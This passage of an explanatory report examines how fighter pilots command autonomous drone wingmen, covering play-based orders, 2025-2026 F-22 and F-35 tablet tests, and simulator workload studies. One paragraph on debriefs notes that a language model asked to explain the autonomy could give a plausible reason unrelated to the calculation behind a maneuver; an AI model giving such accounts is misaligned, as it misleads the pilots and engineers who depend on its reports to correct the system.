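| Leaving the patrol | Return when fuel reaches the reserve; withdraw south if an unidentified aircraft comes within 30 nautical miles | Fuel needed to get home, estimated distance to each contact, and route out |

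The pilot has also chosen the wingman and the task, for a total of seven decisions. If the altitude, sensor policy and conditions for leaving have sensible defaults, the pilot has to make only four in the air. The order does not include permission to fire. Miller and colleagues noted that designers often require a person to supply certain details, such as target designation, even when software could choose them.

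An order to stay in the box "facing north" produces only an intermittent watch if the wingman's best sensors look forward, even if the pilot imagined a constant one. The wingman can watch the north only while flying toward it, and it must eventually turn around to stay in the box. At 420 knots the southward leg takes almost three minutes, during which an opponent at Mach 0.9 would cover about 25 nautical miles. A second wingman, timed to fly north whenever the first flies south, would largely close the gap, which is a good reason to have plays for a whole team.

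The sensor policy creates a harder problem, because the order to withdraw depends on a contact's distance, and a passive sensor can usually find direction much more easily than distance. When a faint contact appears to the north, the software may be unable to tell whether it is 25 miles away or 45. The wingman could use its radar without permission and give away its position, stay and perhaps let the contact come too close, withdraw early and open the gap, or ask a busy pilot. Each choice follows some part of the order, and the pilot has expressed no preference among them. The designers could choose in advance, for example by having the wingman assume the shorter distance, but the pilot would need to know about that choice.

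A U.S. Navy test in December 2025 came fairly close to this example. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes how a simulated F/A-18 directed two real target drones, flown by Hivemind software, to defend designated patrol locations. When two simulated opponents moved toward those locations, the drones responded as tasked. The test supports the idea that software can turn a patrol order into a reaction to an opponent, but NAVAIR did not report a case in which two parts of the order conflicted.

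### Saving attention and hiding behavior

Supporters of abstract orders can cite how pilots' preferences changed in Air Force simulations. Helfrich told the February panel that pilots at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small thing the CCA did. After watching it perform hundreds of times, they asked to see less and began giving it orders more like plays, especially when their own tasks became demanding. This is an anecdote from the official who runs the program, and Jensen told the same audience that the mental burden of managing the extra aircraft was still "quite high". But the change makes sense, because a pilot who is trying to avoid a missile has no time to place eight waypoints and can give a short order at most.

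The objection to short orders is that they work only if the wingman fills the gaps as the pilot would. Miller, one of the approach's main proponents, conceded in *Trust and Delegation* (2014) that his earlier account had been too optimistic. People who delegate to other people rely on shared rules and priorities, which he called a "backplane". A quarterback doesn't have to tell his teammates not to shoot the opposing players. Software has only the rules and priorities its designers gave it, and Miller expected these to interact with the explicit order in surprising ways. He suggested, for example, that the system should warn the supervising pilot before starting a play that would take an aircraft down to its minimum fuel for returning.

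One response is to give early CCAs more deterministic software that carries out common, planned tactics. Ted Conklin, a technical director at the defense company Raytheon, argued for this in Military Times in 2022 because engineers could test and certify such software sooner. Raytheon had a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument is sound within limits, since a pilot can learn a limited set of consistent responses. Collins, by contrast, has advertised Sidekick as adapting its behavior to the pilot's working style. That might suit that pilot, but it could make the same wingman harder to predict for anyone else who takes charge of it.

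Frequent updates create a similar problem. Jensen hopes that a pilot who dislikes something a wingman did will eventually be able to report it after landing and fly with corrected software the next morning. That would be much better than waiting years for a fix, but some of the hundreds of repetitions that built the pilot's trust would have come from an earlier version. If an update changes what a play does but not its name, someone has to tell every pilot who uses it.

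Pilots normally learn why a wingman did something by asking at the debrief. With the current software, Jensen said, engineers had been searching through code to find out, which is far too slow for a squadron. He wants a large language model to explain what the mission autonomy did and why, and Helfrich's team is working out which commands and pieces of logic it can extract for this. The extracted records matter more than the fluency of the explanation, because a language model could give a plausible reason unrelated to the calculation behind the maneuver.

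In the air, the pilot needs something shorter. Miller suggests using the order as a filter, so that the system confirms the initial plan, gives occasional updates and interrupts only when events depart from what the supervisor expected. For the patrol, this could mean drawing the planned track before the wingman starts and alerting the pilot if the wingman has to leave the box. But the software can detect only departures from its own interpretation of the order. If it has misinterpreted "north" or put the box in the wrong place, it will report that everything is going to plan, and the pilot's best chance of catching the mistake is to check the track before accepting it.

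## Which cockpit interfaces have been tested in flight?

Test teams that have described their cockpit hardware have generally used a touchscreen, usually a tablet. Between October 2025 and October 2026, F-22 and F-35 pilots sent orders to an airborne drone in four publicly announced tests, although in one of them the fighter was parked on the ground. The table also includes an earlier Lockheed Martin test with an L-39, a two-seat light jet.

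| Test | Controller and seat | Drones directed | Interface | Link | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-39 test, before the F-22 flights | L-39, back seat | Number not given | Touchscreen | Not given | Real-time commands, not itemized |
| October 2025 | F-22, single seat, in flight | One MQ-20 | Tablet | L3Harris radios and BANSHEE datalink | Mock mission, not itemized |
| February 2026 | F-22, single seat, in flight | One MQ-20 | Autonodyne's Bashi, hardware not stated | Tactical datalink, not named | Maneuvers, waypoint changes, patrol, simulated engagement |
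| Announced May 2026 | F-35, single seat, on the ground | One MQ-20 | Bashi, with a tablet | Satellites in low orbit | Maneuvers, waypoint changes, passing aircraft positions to the F-35 |
| October 2026 | F-22, single seat, in flight | One YFQ-44A | Not identified | Not identified | Maneuvers and simulated combat tasks |

Crews have directed drones in other flights too. Joseph Trevithick writes in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* that the extent of any secret testing with the F-22 is unknown.

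### The first F-22 test

The October 2025 flight took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range. General Atomics provided the MQ-20, L3Harris provided the radios, and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22, did the work on the fighter. According to Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025), General Atomics called the flight the first known demonstration of its kind for the F-22.

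Sources disagree about the date of the F-22 flight test. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) and Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) give October 21, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* gives October 17. October 21 is more likely right because General Atomics took part in the flight and published that date.

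The pilot entered orders on a tablet connected to the F-22's GRACE module. GRACE, short for Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment, lets engineers add other companies' software to the fighter more easily. An L3Harris radio sent the orders to a matching radio on the MQ-20, where General Atomics' mission autonomy software executed them.

Connecting the F-22 to the MQ-20 by radio was an achievement in itself. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, the F-22 is older than the F-35 and has less advanced communications. Its pilots also work under strict limits on radio and radar emissions, and sharing data even with other crewed aircraft has been difficult. FlightGlobal considers the F-35 better suited to CCAs in some ways and further along in the technical work.

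The link in this test may also differ from the one F-22 pilots eventually use. TWZ judged in an earlier article that the Air Force would very likely use the Inter-Flight Data Link, which F-22s already use to share data with one another and which is hard to intercept or jam. A different link could change how quickly an order arrives and how much the wingman can send back, even if the pilot's screen stays the same.

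The companies described a mock combat mission but did not say which orders the pilot gave, how many, or how long each took. Lockheed Martin (2025) quoted the head of its Skunk Works division, OJ Sanchez, on "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit". The flight is good evidence that a pilot could send an order from a tablet in an F-22 to a drone, but the companies published nothing that would let an outsider judge whether doing so was simple.

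### Bashi and the missing tablet

The February 2026 test used an interface called Bashi, from the software company Autonodyne. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) lists the tasks in the test but does not say whether Bashi ran on a tablet, one of the F-22's own displays or something else.

Other reports fill this gap with claims the release does not support. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* claims that the February test replaced the tablet setup with government autonomy software running on the F-22. But the pilot still needs a way to enter orders, whichever software interprets them. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) places Bashi aboard the MQ-20, which has no cockpit. General Atomics says only that the F-22 sent its commands through Bashi.

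In announcing the F-35 test in May, General Atomics said that the pilot sent commands "via a tablet in the cockpit" and that the F-35 sent them through Bashi. This probably means that Bashi was running on the tablet. The same arrangement is plausible for the F-22 flight in February, but the February release doesn't confirm it, so it is too early to say that the F-22 moved beyond tablets with that flight.

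The release on the February flight describes the F-22 as the command aircraft and the MQ-20 as carrying out its orders, so the release's phrase "live engagement between the MQ-20 and the F-22" does not seem to mean a mock dogfight between the two. Air Force Times describes the combat task as a simulated engagement of airborne threats.

In the May test, the pilot directed the MQ-20 to send data on nearby aircraft back to the F-35. A pilot needs that return link when a wingman searches ahead of the fighter. The data came from ADS-B, a system through which aircraft broadcast their own positions, mainly for air traffic control. An enemy fighter would have no reason to broadcast its position, so the flight tested the link but not the harder task of finding an aircraft that is trying to hide.

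The F-35 was on the ground, so its pilot could look at the tablet for as long as necessary without having to fly the aircraft. The result is evidence about the software and the satellite link, but not about using a tablet in flight.

### An F-22 directs a real CCA

Crewed fighters flew alongside both American CCAs during the summer of 2026, but they did not control the drones on those flights, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The article includes a photograph from one of these flights, showing an F-35A in formation with a YFQ-44A that July.

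At the time, Anduril said that its work on control from a fighter had already moved from software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing to tests on the aircraft itself. Software-in-the-loop tests run the control software against a simulated aircraft, while hardware-in-the-loop tests connect it to the actual computers and other equipment, which can reveal timing and connection faults that simulation alone misses.

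An F-22 pilot directed a real CCA in early October, in the first announced flight of this kind. The Air Force described the pilot's orders only as "high-level tactical directives" and, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, gave no details of the autonomy software. Summaries of the announcement by ExecutiveGov and Stassis do not identify the cockpit interface or the datalink.

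This flight used the most relevant aircraft of the series, but it is one of the least informative about the cockpit interface. The Air Force might have used a tablet, given the earlier tests, but the term "airborne quarterback" describes only the pilot's role, so it doesn't identify the controls the pilot used.

The test involved the people who will have to use the system, including Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron. The 309th Software Engineering Group took part in both this test and the F-35 test, so at least one government software team had experience with both fighters.

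Over the year, the tests moved from a stand-in drone to a real CCA, and from a company-funded flight to one that the Air Force announced as its own. They still used only one wingman, while Kendall's planning assumption gave each fighter two. A second wingman would make it possible for the pilot to send an order to the wrong aircraft, lose track of which one had accepted it, or put both in the same place.

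Lockheed Martin claims in *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* that it has demonstrated a tablet interface that can direct multiple drones from an F-22 or F-35. The publication does not report how many drones a pilot of either aircraft directed in flight. It also describes a separate exercise in which a pilot in one aircraft used a touchscreen to give real-time commands to AI-controlled aircraft. That exercise may have involved the L-39 that Skunk Works used as a drone controller, since TWZ published a photograph of a touchscreen in its back seat. A person in that seat can direct drones while the pilot in front flies, but an F-22 pilot would have to do both.

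### Why engineers started with tablets

John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, told reporters in September 2024 that Air Force opinion varied on the right way to control drones, but that there was wide agreement that a tablet or other touch-based device might be the fastest way to begin experimenting. He added, "It may not be the end state."

Much of the saving comes from leaving the fighter's own software alone. Engineers have to test changes to that software carefully because a mistake could affect how the aircraft flies, navigates or uses its weapons. A programmer can rearrange a confusing menu on a separate tablet with much less risk to the aircraft, which would suit the overnight corrections Jensen wants.

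A tablet may save engineers from changing the flight controls, but it still has to connect to a transmitter. In the first F-22 test, the tablet worked through GRACE and a radio, both of which engineers had to add to the aircraft.

A tablet can also be used in different types of fighter. Pilots used Bashi in an airborne F-22 in February and in a parked F-35 in the test announced in May. Lockheed Martin calls its own interface "hardware-agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on one particular device. The Air Force is considering the F-16, F-15E, F-15EX and F-35A as controllers after the F-22. If they all used the same interface, pilots who changed aircraft would not have to learn a new one, and the Air Force would not have to wait for each fighter's next software upgrade.

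National Security Journal puts the cost of each F-22 kit at about $86,000, including the tablet, cables, communication tools and integration work. That is about 0.3 percent of the price of a CCA, using Helfrich's upper figure of roughly $30 million. If the kit proved a poor way to give orders, the Air Force could replace it without losing much money.

A touchscreen also works well for orders about places. To set up the patrol north of a tanker, a pilot can drag a box over a map and see where it lies in relation to the tanker. Entering the same box as coordinates would take longer, and a wrong digit would be harder to spot. A touchscreen may be the best interface available before takeoff or on the way to the fight, when the pilot has time to look down.

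### A hand, a glance and a lap

The objections to a tablet become serious once the pilot is maneuvering. An F-22 pilot normally flies with the right hand on the control stick and the left on the throttles. Switches on both let the pilot operate the radar, weapons and other systems without letting go. To use a tablet, the pilot has to take one hand off these controls. In a five-g turn, the arm reaching for the screen also feels five times as heavy, which makes it harder to touch a small symbol with a gloved finger.

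A fighter's head-up display puts flight and weapons information in the pilot's line of sight, but using a tablet on the lap requires looking down and then finding the outside picture again. If an order takes five selections at two seconds each, two jets closing at 17 nautical miles a minute would come almost three nautical miles closer in those ten seconds. The pilot might break the task into short glances, but would then need to remember which selections were done.

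Fitting a tablet into a fighter cockpit is also difficult because there is little space around the pilot, whose lap may already hold notes or a checklist. The tablet must stay in place during hard maneuvers, keep clear of the controls and not injure the pilot during an ejection. A good mount can solve many of these problems, but it may be hard to find a position where the pilot can easily see and reach the tablet without it blocking something else.

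Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, said on a podcast in 2024 that the work with Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units, had begun with tablets. After flying in a jet with one, he recalled, "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about where the drone was and what it would do next. His company builds the drones that such tablets would control, so his account is more persuasive than the same complaint from a competitor. But General Atomics also sells autonomy software, so it would benefit if the Air Force decides that pilots should do less of the directing.

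His remark combines two problems. One is handling the device while flying, which a better screen, a better mount or a switch on the stick might make easier. The other is keeping track of a second aircraft in space and time, which a pilot would have to do even with a perfect screen. Atwood linked the early tablets to a desire for detailed control. If the pilot was placing individual waypoints, some of the difficulty may have come from giving such detailed orders rather than from the tablet. The same tablet might have been much easier to use if the pilot needed only two touches to start a team-level play.

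The February test included waypoint changes and a combat air patrol. General Atomics did not report how long the pilot spent on either. Comparing those times would have been useful because the patrol leaves more of the work to the software.

### Buttons, voice and built-in displays

A pilot can also command a wingman without a touchscreen. In Have Raider, the F-16 wingman responded when the lead pilot pressed a button or rocked the wings. Rocking the wings let the pilot keep both hands on the controls, but it could convey very little, and a pilot in combat can't reserve certain maneuvers for signaling.

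Switches on the stick and throttle would be a more practical way to give a few urgent orders. A pilot could learn one press for "withdraw" and another for "rejoin", and give either order by touch without looking down. But the number of switches is limited, and most are already in use. If a radar switch also controlled a wingman in another mode, a pilot who forgot which mode was on could send the wrong command to the wrong aircraft. Switches are also poorly suited to describing a new patrol area.

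Voice commands would leave the pilot's hands and eyes free, and they resemble how pilots already direct human wingmen. But a pilot in a hard turn strains to breathe and may be speaking over radio calls from other aircraft. The software would have to distinguish orders to the drone from remarks to people, and confirm anything it might have misheard. That confirmation would either add to the noise or require the pilot to look at a display. General Atomics mentions neither voice commands nor commands from the stick and throttle in its accounts of the three MQ-20 tests.

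Using the fighter's built-in displays would remove the need for a separate device on the pilot's lap. The wingman's track could appear on the same map as the pilot's own route and the enemy contacts, so the pilot would not have to compare two displays that might use different scales or update at different times. GRACE could make this easier on the F-22 because it was designed to accept new software. The pilot would still have to look at the display and select options, though, and the wingman's symbols would take up space needed for those the pilot relies on to survive.

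A combination may work better than any one of these. The pilot could set up several plays on a touchscreen before the fight, see them on the fighter's main map and use a switch on the throttle to start one they had already checked. The pilot would then not have to draw boxes on the touchscreen during a turn. But if none of the prepared plays suited what the enemy did, the pilot would have to go back to the touchscreen during the fight.

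### What the testers have not published

General Atomics' three releases give no error rates, response times or measurements of the pilot's workload, and neither do ExecutiveGov's and Stassis's accounts of the Air Force's October 2026 announcement. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, praised the February mission's "flawless execution". That might mean that the drone carried out every order it received, but the pilot may still have had to enter an order twice, chosen the wrong waypoint and corrected it, or drifted off altitude while looking down.

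Testers can record these things without much difficulty. A tablet can log when the pilot first touches it, when it sends the order and when the wingman accepts the order. Testers can compare the order sent with the one the pilot meant to give. An eye-tracking camera can show how long the pilot looked away, and the fighter's flight data can show how its height, speed and heading changed in the meantime. The most useful test would compare the same orders given by tablet, switch and voice, first in level flight and then while another aircraft was attacking.

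Without such a comparison, the number of tablet tests is better evidence of how easily engineers can install tablets than of how well pilots can fight with them. The Air Force may already have some of these measurements, since it plans to use data from the October 2026 flight for further software integration, developmental testing and developing its ideas for using CCAs.

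## Do autonomous wingmen reduce a pilot's workload or add to it?

Autonomous wingmen both reduce a pilot's workload and add to it. A wingman can take over jobs such as searching part of the sky, but the pilot then has to give it orders and check that it has interpreted them correctly. The best published evidence on the balance comes from a simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German military university. Fighter crews there directed several drones through full missions, and no crew felt overwhelmed. But the researchers gave the crews very little flying to do. They also compared ways of directing drones only with one another, so it is unclear how hard the same missions would have been without drones.

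### Work removed and work created

Wingmen most clearly reduce the demands on a pilot's attention when they help search for opponents. If a wingman watches the north, the pilot can leave the fighter's radar pointing east and look at the wingman's contacts when they appear. This helps less if both aircraft detect the same opponent and the display shows two symbols, because the pilot then has to work out whether there are two opponents or one.

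Wingmen that carry weapons or take the exposed position offer large tactical benefits, but they do little to reduce how much the pilot has to think about on the way to the fight. Extra missiles let the formation fight longer, but they also add a decision about which aircraft should shoot. A wingman that flies ahead may keep the fighter out of reach of enemy missiles and spare the pilot some hard defensive turns.

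The new work begins with choosing and entering an order. The pilot then has to compare the wingman's track with the intended one, sort out any misunderstanding and respond to the wingman's requests. On the patrol north of the tanker, for example, the wingman would request permission to use its radar while the pilot was busy identifying a faint contact. A wingman could therefore lower the pilot's average workload over an hour but still raise it during the two most important minutes.

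The effect on workload also depends on whether CCAs replace human wingmen or join them. A flight leader already directs human wingmen, who know the purpose of the mission and can point out a mistake in the leader's orders. If software took a wingman's place, the leader might have more to do. If the formation keeps its human wingmen, the leader will have to give orders to the CCAs as well.

### How researchers measure workload

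The most common tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) explains that people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their own performance, effort and frustration, and the ratings are combined into one score. The questionnaire is cheap and captures strain that an observer can't see. But pilots usually fill it in after the mission, so a moderate score for 40 minutes may not reflect half a minute in which the pilot lost track of what was happening.

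Researchers can test how much attention a pilot has to spare by adding a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a certain symbol appears. If the pilot starts missing symbols when the main job gets harder, little attention was left over. This can reveal overload that a pilot doesn't notice or doesn't want to admit. The result depends on the task, though, because watching for a symbol competes with reading a map much more than listening for a word does.

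*Using Eye Tracker To Evaluate Cockpit Design* (2021) tested eye tracking on only one pilot, who flew a circuit and landing in a simulator, and concluded that it could estimate changes in mental load without getting in the pilot's way. A long look at a wingman's symbol could mean confusion, suspicion or interest rather than a heavier load, so eye data is most useful alongside another measure. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined bodily signals with behavior to classify workload, partly so that a machine could detect when its operator was struggling. A wingman with that information could delay a minor question until the pilot had finished a turn.

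Response times are the easiest measure to collect, but a pilot can give a bad order quickly, and the time spent entering an order doesn't include the time spent deciding on it and checking the result.

Researchers have also modeled the workload of a pilot who directs drones in an air-to-air mission. Such a model divides the job into small tasks, rates each one's demand on the eyes, ears, hands and mind, and adds up the demands of tasks that overlap. Designers can use it to find tasks that will conflict before they build a cockpit. The accuracy of its predictions depends on the demands and timings that modelers enter, and they have few real measurements for combat with CCAs.

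### German fighter crews with three drones

Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested eight German Air Force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. In the first experiment, each led three armed drones through four missions, which included scouting and attacking ground targets and dealing with missile sites that appeared without warning. In two missions, the crew members scheduled every drone task by hand. In the other two, planning software scheduled the tasks, but the crew members could still choose the drone, the order of tasks or the exact time.

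The software saved an average of only 0.9 seconds per task. This probably understates the benefit, because the researchers deleted all times over 20 seconds, most of which came from manual planning. Manual planning was much slower when a new task affected others already in the schedule. The crews made three planning errors by hand, which took about 180 seconds on average to find and fix, and two with the software, which took about 20 seconds. Two fighters can close a 50-mile gap in about 180 seconds, but five errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

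Orders to the whole team saved more time. When a situation needed several drones, giving one team order was on average 9.5 seconds faster than ordering each aircraft separately. The software turned these team orders into 105 individual tasks, and the crews reassigned only nine to another aircraft. In all nine cases, the software had given the task to the crewed fighter, and its pilot didn't want to do it.

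The crews then flew six full missions at three levels of difficulty. They completed all of them and reported high trust in the drones, and Heilemann and colleagues found that the crews kept monitoring to a minimum. This is encouraging, but the drones were more dependable than real ones are likely to be, and the researchers wanted future studies to include some failures. A sensible pilot would check a wingman more often if it sometimes made mistakes, and this would add to the workload even on days when it made none.

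The simulator also relieved the crews of much of their ordinary work. The researchers automated radar control and system management, and assumed flying the aircraft would take very little effort. The crews used the autopilot more than 70 percent of the time. Heilemann and colleagues acknowledge that, in most situations, directing the drones was therefore similar to working at a ground control station. The result shows a fighter pilot can manage several drones when managing them is the main job.

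Two other accounts from Munich are also favorable. In *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Manned-Unmanned Teaming Concept*, Schwerd and Schulte (2020) reported very high trust and found that pilots chose more automation when time was short. In *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019), the University of the Bundeswehr Munich announced four weeks of trials with two pilots each week, or eight in total. Heilemann and colleagues also studied eight pilots, so all three accounts may describe largely the same people and should not count as three independent results.

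In earlier work at Munich, Gangl set out in a doctoral thesis to let the pilot of a single-seat fighter manage several combat drones while also controlling the fighter and its equipment. Heilemann and colleagues write that in trials from this line of work, having the drones divide a complex order among themselves reduced pilots' awareness of the situation and their control over it, and made the pilots complacent. This was one reason the later design lets the pilot step in at several levels. Automation can make orders easier to give but leave the pilot with a harder job when something goes wrong.

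### Nine seconds for an order

The most detailed measurements come from *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a German doctoral dissertation on directing drones from a fighter. In one experiment, eight fighter pilots each played 12 short missions in which they had to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a river. They assigned targets to three drones by touchscreen gesture, by voice, or by looking at a symbol and pressing buttons on the stick and throttle. In a fourth condition, they could choose freely among these methods.

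| Method | Median time per order | Median of each pilot's fastest tenth | Targets attacked | Median NASA-TLX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen gesture | 8.9 s | 4.3 s | 85.5% | 50.8 |
| Voice | 9.1 s | 5.8 s | 84.8% | 53.8 |
| Gaze and buttons | 10.4 s | 3.8 s | 81.7% | 56.3 |
| Free choice | Counted under the method used | Counted under the method used | 83.9% | 49.6 |

Nine seconds is a long time for an order that specifies little more than a target and perhaps a drone. Under good conditions, the same pilots could give one in about half that time. They were slowed mainly by symbols crowding together on the map, which made it hard to select the right one by touch or gaze. When this happened in the free-choice missions, they switched from gaze to voice. A real air battle would crowd the map in the same way, since aircraft tend to converge on whatever both sides are fighting over.

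The workload scores differed significantly between methods, although the largest gap was less than seven points. The scores didn't predict how many targets a pilot attacked, and they didn't match the answers to Dudek's separate questionnaire, in which pilots rated voice the least demanding method. When pilots had a choice, they chose voice for about three-quarters of their orders. They said reliability mattered most to them and workload much less. Anyone who judged the methods by a single workload measure could easily have chosen a different one from the pilots.

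The secondary tasks explain part of the disagreement. In some missions the pilots had to listen to radio traffic and say "check" when they heard their call sign. In others they had to press a button when a red triangle appeared on the map. They did worse on the radio task when also giving orders by voice, and worse on the triangle task when giving orders with their hands. So voice orders interfere with listening to the radio, which is often busiest during combat.

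In Dudek's experiment, the fighter circled automatically, so the pilots did not have to fly it. The radio and triangle tasks represented the rest of a pilot's work, but each was far simpler than defending an aircraft. The nine-second median therefore probably reflects favorable conditions, although the pilots had trained for only three hours and might have become faster with months of practice.

### Repairs, questions and checks

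In another of Dudek's trials, ten fighter pilots used three drones and their own aircraft to attack two missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Afterward, Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot and asked what the pilot had been trying to do. He counted 178 cases in which the pilots used a function correctly, 39 in which they used one wrongly and 22 in which they overlooked or avoided a suitable one. He treated a run of similar actions as one case and judged suitability himself, so these counts are not error rates per order. They are more useful for showing where extra work comes from.

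Only seven of the 39 mistakes were slips, such as pressing the wrong button. In 16 cases the pilot accepted a default height for a scouting task that put the drone above the clouds, where it could not take a usable picture. In nine more, the software gave the task to an aircraft other than the one the pilot intended, and in five of these it chose the pilot's own. A default saves time when the order is given, but if it is wrong, the pilot has to notice that the picture is missing, work out why and send the drone back.

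Pilots put more effort into positioning the drones than one might expect for aircraft that fly themselves. In 56 of the 178 correct cases, they were moving drones away from a threat, placing them ready for a later task or making up for poor positioning by the software. Better tactics could remove only some of that work, because pilots will still want to position a drone for plans the drone doesn't have. In four cases, the pilots decided not to delegate because they thought they could scout a target faster with their own sensors than by waiting for a drone to get there.

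The drones' questions were unpopular with six pilots who rated the whole system after a similar mission. A large majority wanted more control over when they answered, and some said the questions broke the flow of the mission. The pilots preferred spoken status reports, partly because these mostly used standard phrases they already knew, although a few found the reports too frequent. In a preliminary study with ten officers and officer candidates, questions that offered more freedom of choice took longer to answer. A wingman that asks the pilot to approve one proposed action will take less of the pilot's time than one that offers several, but the action it proposes may not be the best one.

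Dudek also measured how long pilots took to use advice from software. Eight pilots had 20 seconds between targets to choose an attack direction and a fuze setting that would destroy enemy vehicles and spare neutral ones nearby. When the software proposed a setting first, the median time was 6.3 seconds. When pilots chose first and the software then criticized their choice, the median was 10.6 seconds and their workload scores were higher. Both versions were set up to give wrong answers for four of 24 targets, and pilots took longer on those.

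Designers need to allow time for pilots to check a computer's proposal, even when it is right. The quickest decision with the critic took 1.1 seconds, on a target where the standard setting already worked, while the quickest with a computer's proposal took 2.2 seconds. Dudek suggests that pilots spent longer examining a solution when the software had produced it. The extra checking was sensible, since they had been told the software could be wrong.

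### How many wingmen can one pilot direct?

Robotics researchers use a simple formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can manage. Its two inputs are neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it ready to be left alone again.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

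Suppose a wingman can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of the pilot's attention. The estimated number of aircraft one pilot can direct is (60 + 12) / 12, or six, because the first needs attention again just as the pilot finishes with the sixth. This assumes the pilot does nothing else. If flying and fighting leave only a quarter of the pilot's attention for the wingmen, 12 seconds of work takes 48 seconds, and the estimate falls to (60 + 48) / 48, or 2.25.

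Neglect time would probably fall in combat too, because orders go out of date faster. All the numbers in this table are illustrative and were not measured on a CCA.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingmen are the pilot's only job, quiet phase | 60 s | 12 s | 6 |
| Quarter of attention available, quiet phase | 60 s | 48 s | 2.25 |
| Wingmen are the only job, fast-changing fight | 20 s | 12 s | 2.7 |
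| Quarter of attention available, fast-changing fight | 20 s | 48 s | 1.4 |

The formula assumes that wingmen need attention one at a time. In a fight, one event such as a missile launch could make them all need it at once, and the last wingman in line might wait 48 seconds while two opposing jets flew almost 14 nautical miles closer to each other. The formula also leaves out mistakes, the time it takes to recall what each wingman was doing, and the damage a late order can cause. But it also treats every aircraft as a separate job. The Munich results suggest that a team order for four wingmen can take little longer than one for two, so a good set of plays could raise the number well above the estimate.

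The most optimistic evidence on how many aircraft one person can supervise comes from pilots on the ground. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied pilots who supervised simulated delivery drones for Wing, a drone delivery company that took part in the research. They found no significant difference in overall workload between 25 to 30 drones in the air and 80 to 100. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, speech, eye movements and muscle activity, and asked the pilots for ratings during the task. The estimates generally stayed within the normal range, even when other aircraft approached or the weather turned bad.

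Adams and colleagues say that this debunks the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. That goes too far for a study with six pilots, all of whom supervised the larger fleet in their second session, when they had more practice. With so few pilots, a real difference may not reach statistical significance. The study does support the narrower point that the number of aircraft matters little when each one can handle routine trouble by itself. The delivery pilots mostly watched for conflicts and could pause operations in bad weather, whereas a CCA pilot has to make tactical choices for each wingman and cannot pause combat.

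Published simulator work on fighters covers roughly the same number of uncrewed aircraft per fighter as the Air Force has discussed. The Munich group describes teams of three to five uncrewed vehicles with one command aircraft, while Kendall planned for two per fighter and spoke of as many as five. None of these figures establishes a limit. A pilot may be able to direct several times as many aircraft on the way to a fight as during it, so a single ratio for the whole mission leaves out the most important difference.

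### Claims of relief

Lockheed Martin said after Have Raider that effective teaming reduces a pilot's heavy workload. *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*, by Mehling, Viertler and Paul, says more cautiously that for helicopter crews, giving a drone tasks instead of steering it "may reduce workload". All three work for ESG, a German company that took part in the project. Their claim is easy to believe if the alternative is steering the drone by hand. But it doesn't show that a crew with a drone has less to do than a crew without one, which is what people usually have in mind when they hear that a wingman will relieve the pilot.

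In the American program, Helfrich described pilots growing comfortable with simpler orders, while Jensen said the burden was still high. Both can be right if practice reduces the burden from a very high starting point. Team orders saved time in Munich, which suggests they would have eased Atwood's early struggle with a tablet.

### From a simulator seat to a turning fighter

Some of the Munich findings should hold in a real cockpit. In flight, a team order will still replace several separate ones, and a spoken order will still compete with the radio. Misunderstandings over defaults should also recur, since they arose when the software did something the pilot didn't expect. The times and workload scores are much less likely to transfer.

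Some of the pilots told Dudek that the simulated enemy fighters were too harmless and that the system located enemy positions too precisely. If those positions were uncertain, a pilot would have to spend more time deciding what to order before touching the screen. A pilot in real danger could also focus on the nearest threat and stop watching the wingmen, which a volunteer has less reason to do when he or she knows the missiles are simulated.

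A fixed simulator also can't reproduce acceleration, which would slow both spoken and touchscreen orders. Heilemann and colleagues warn that even without acceleration, giving orders may take too long when time is critical.

More automation in the fighter itself could free some of the pilot's attention. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program studied this in L-29 jet trainers operated by the University of Iowa. As the agency described the work in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat made the control movements that software called for, so that the pilot in the back felt as if a computer were flying while he or she worked on a battle management task. Researchers recorded the back-seat pilot's bodily responses and compared the time spent on the task with the time spent looking outside to check on the flying. A pilot who doesn't trust the automation will keep checking on it, using time that it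 was supposed to free for the wingmen.

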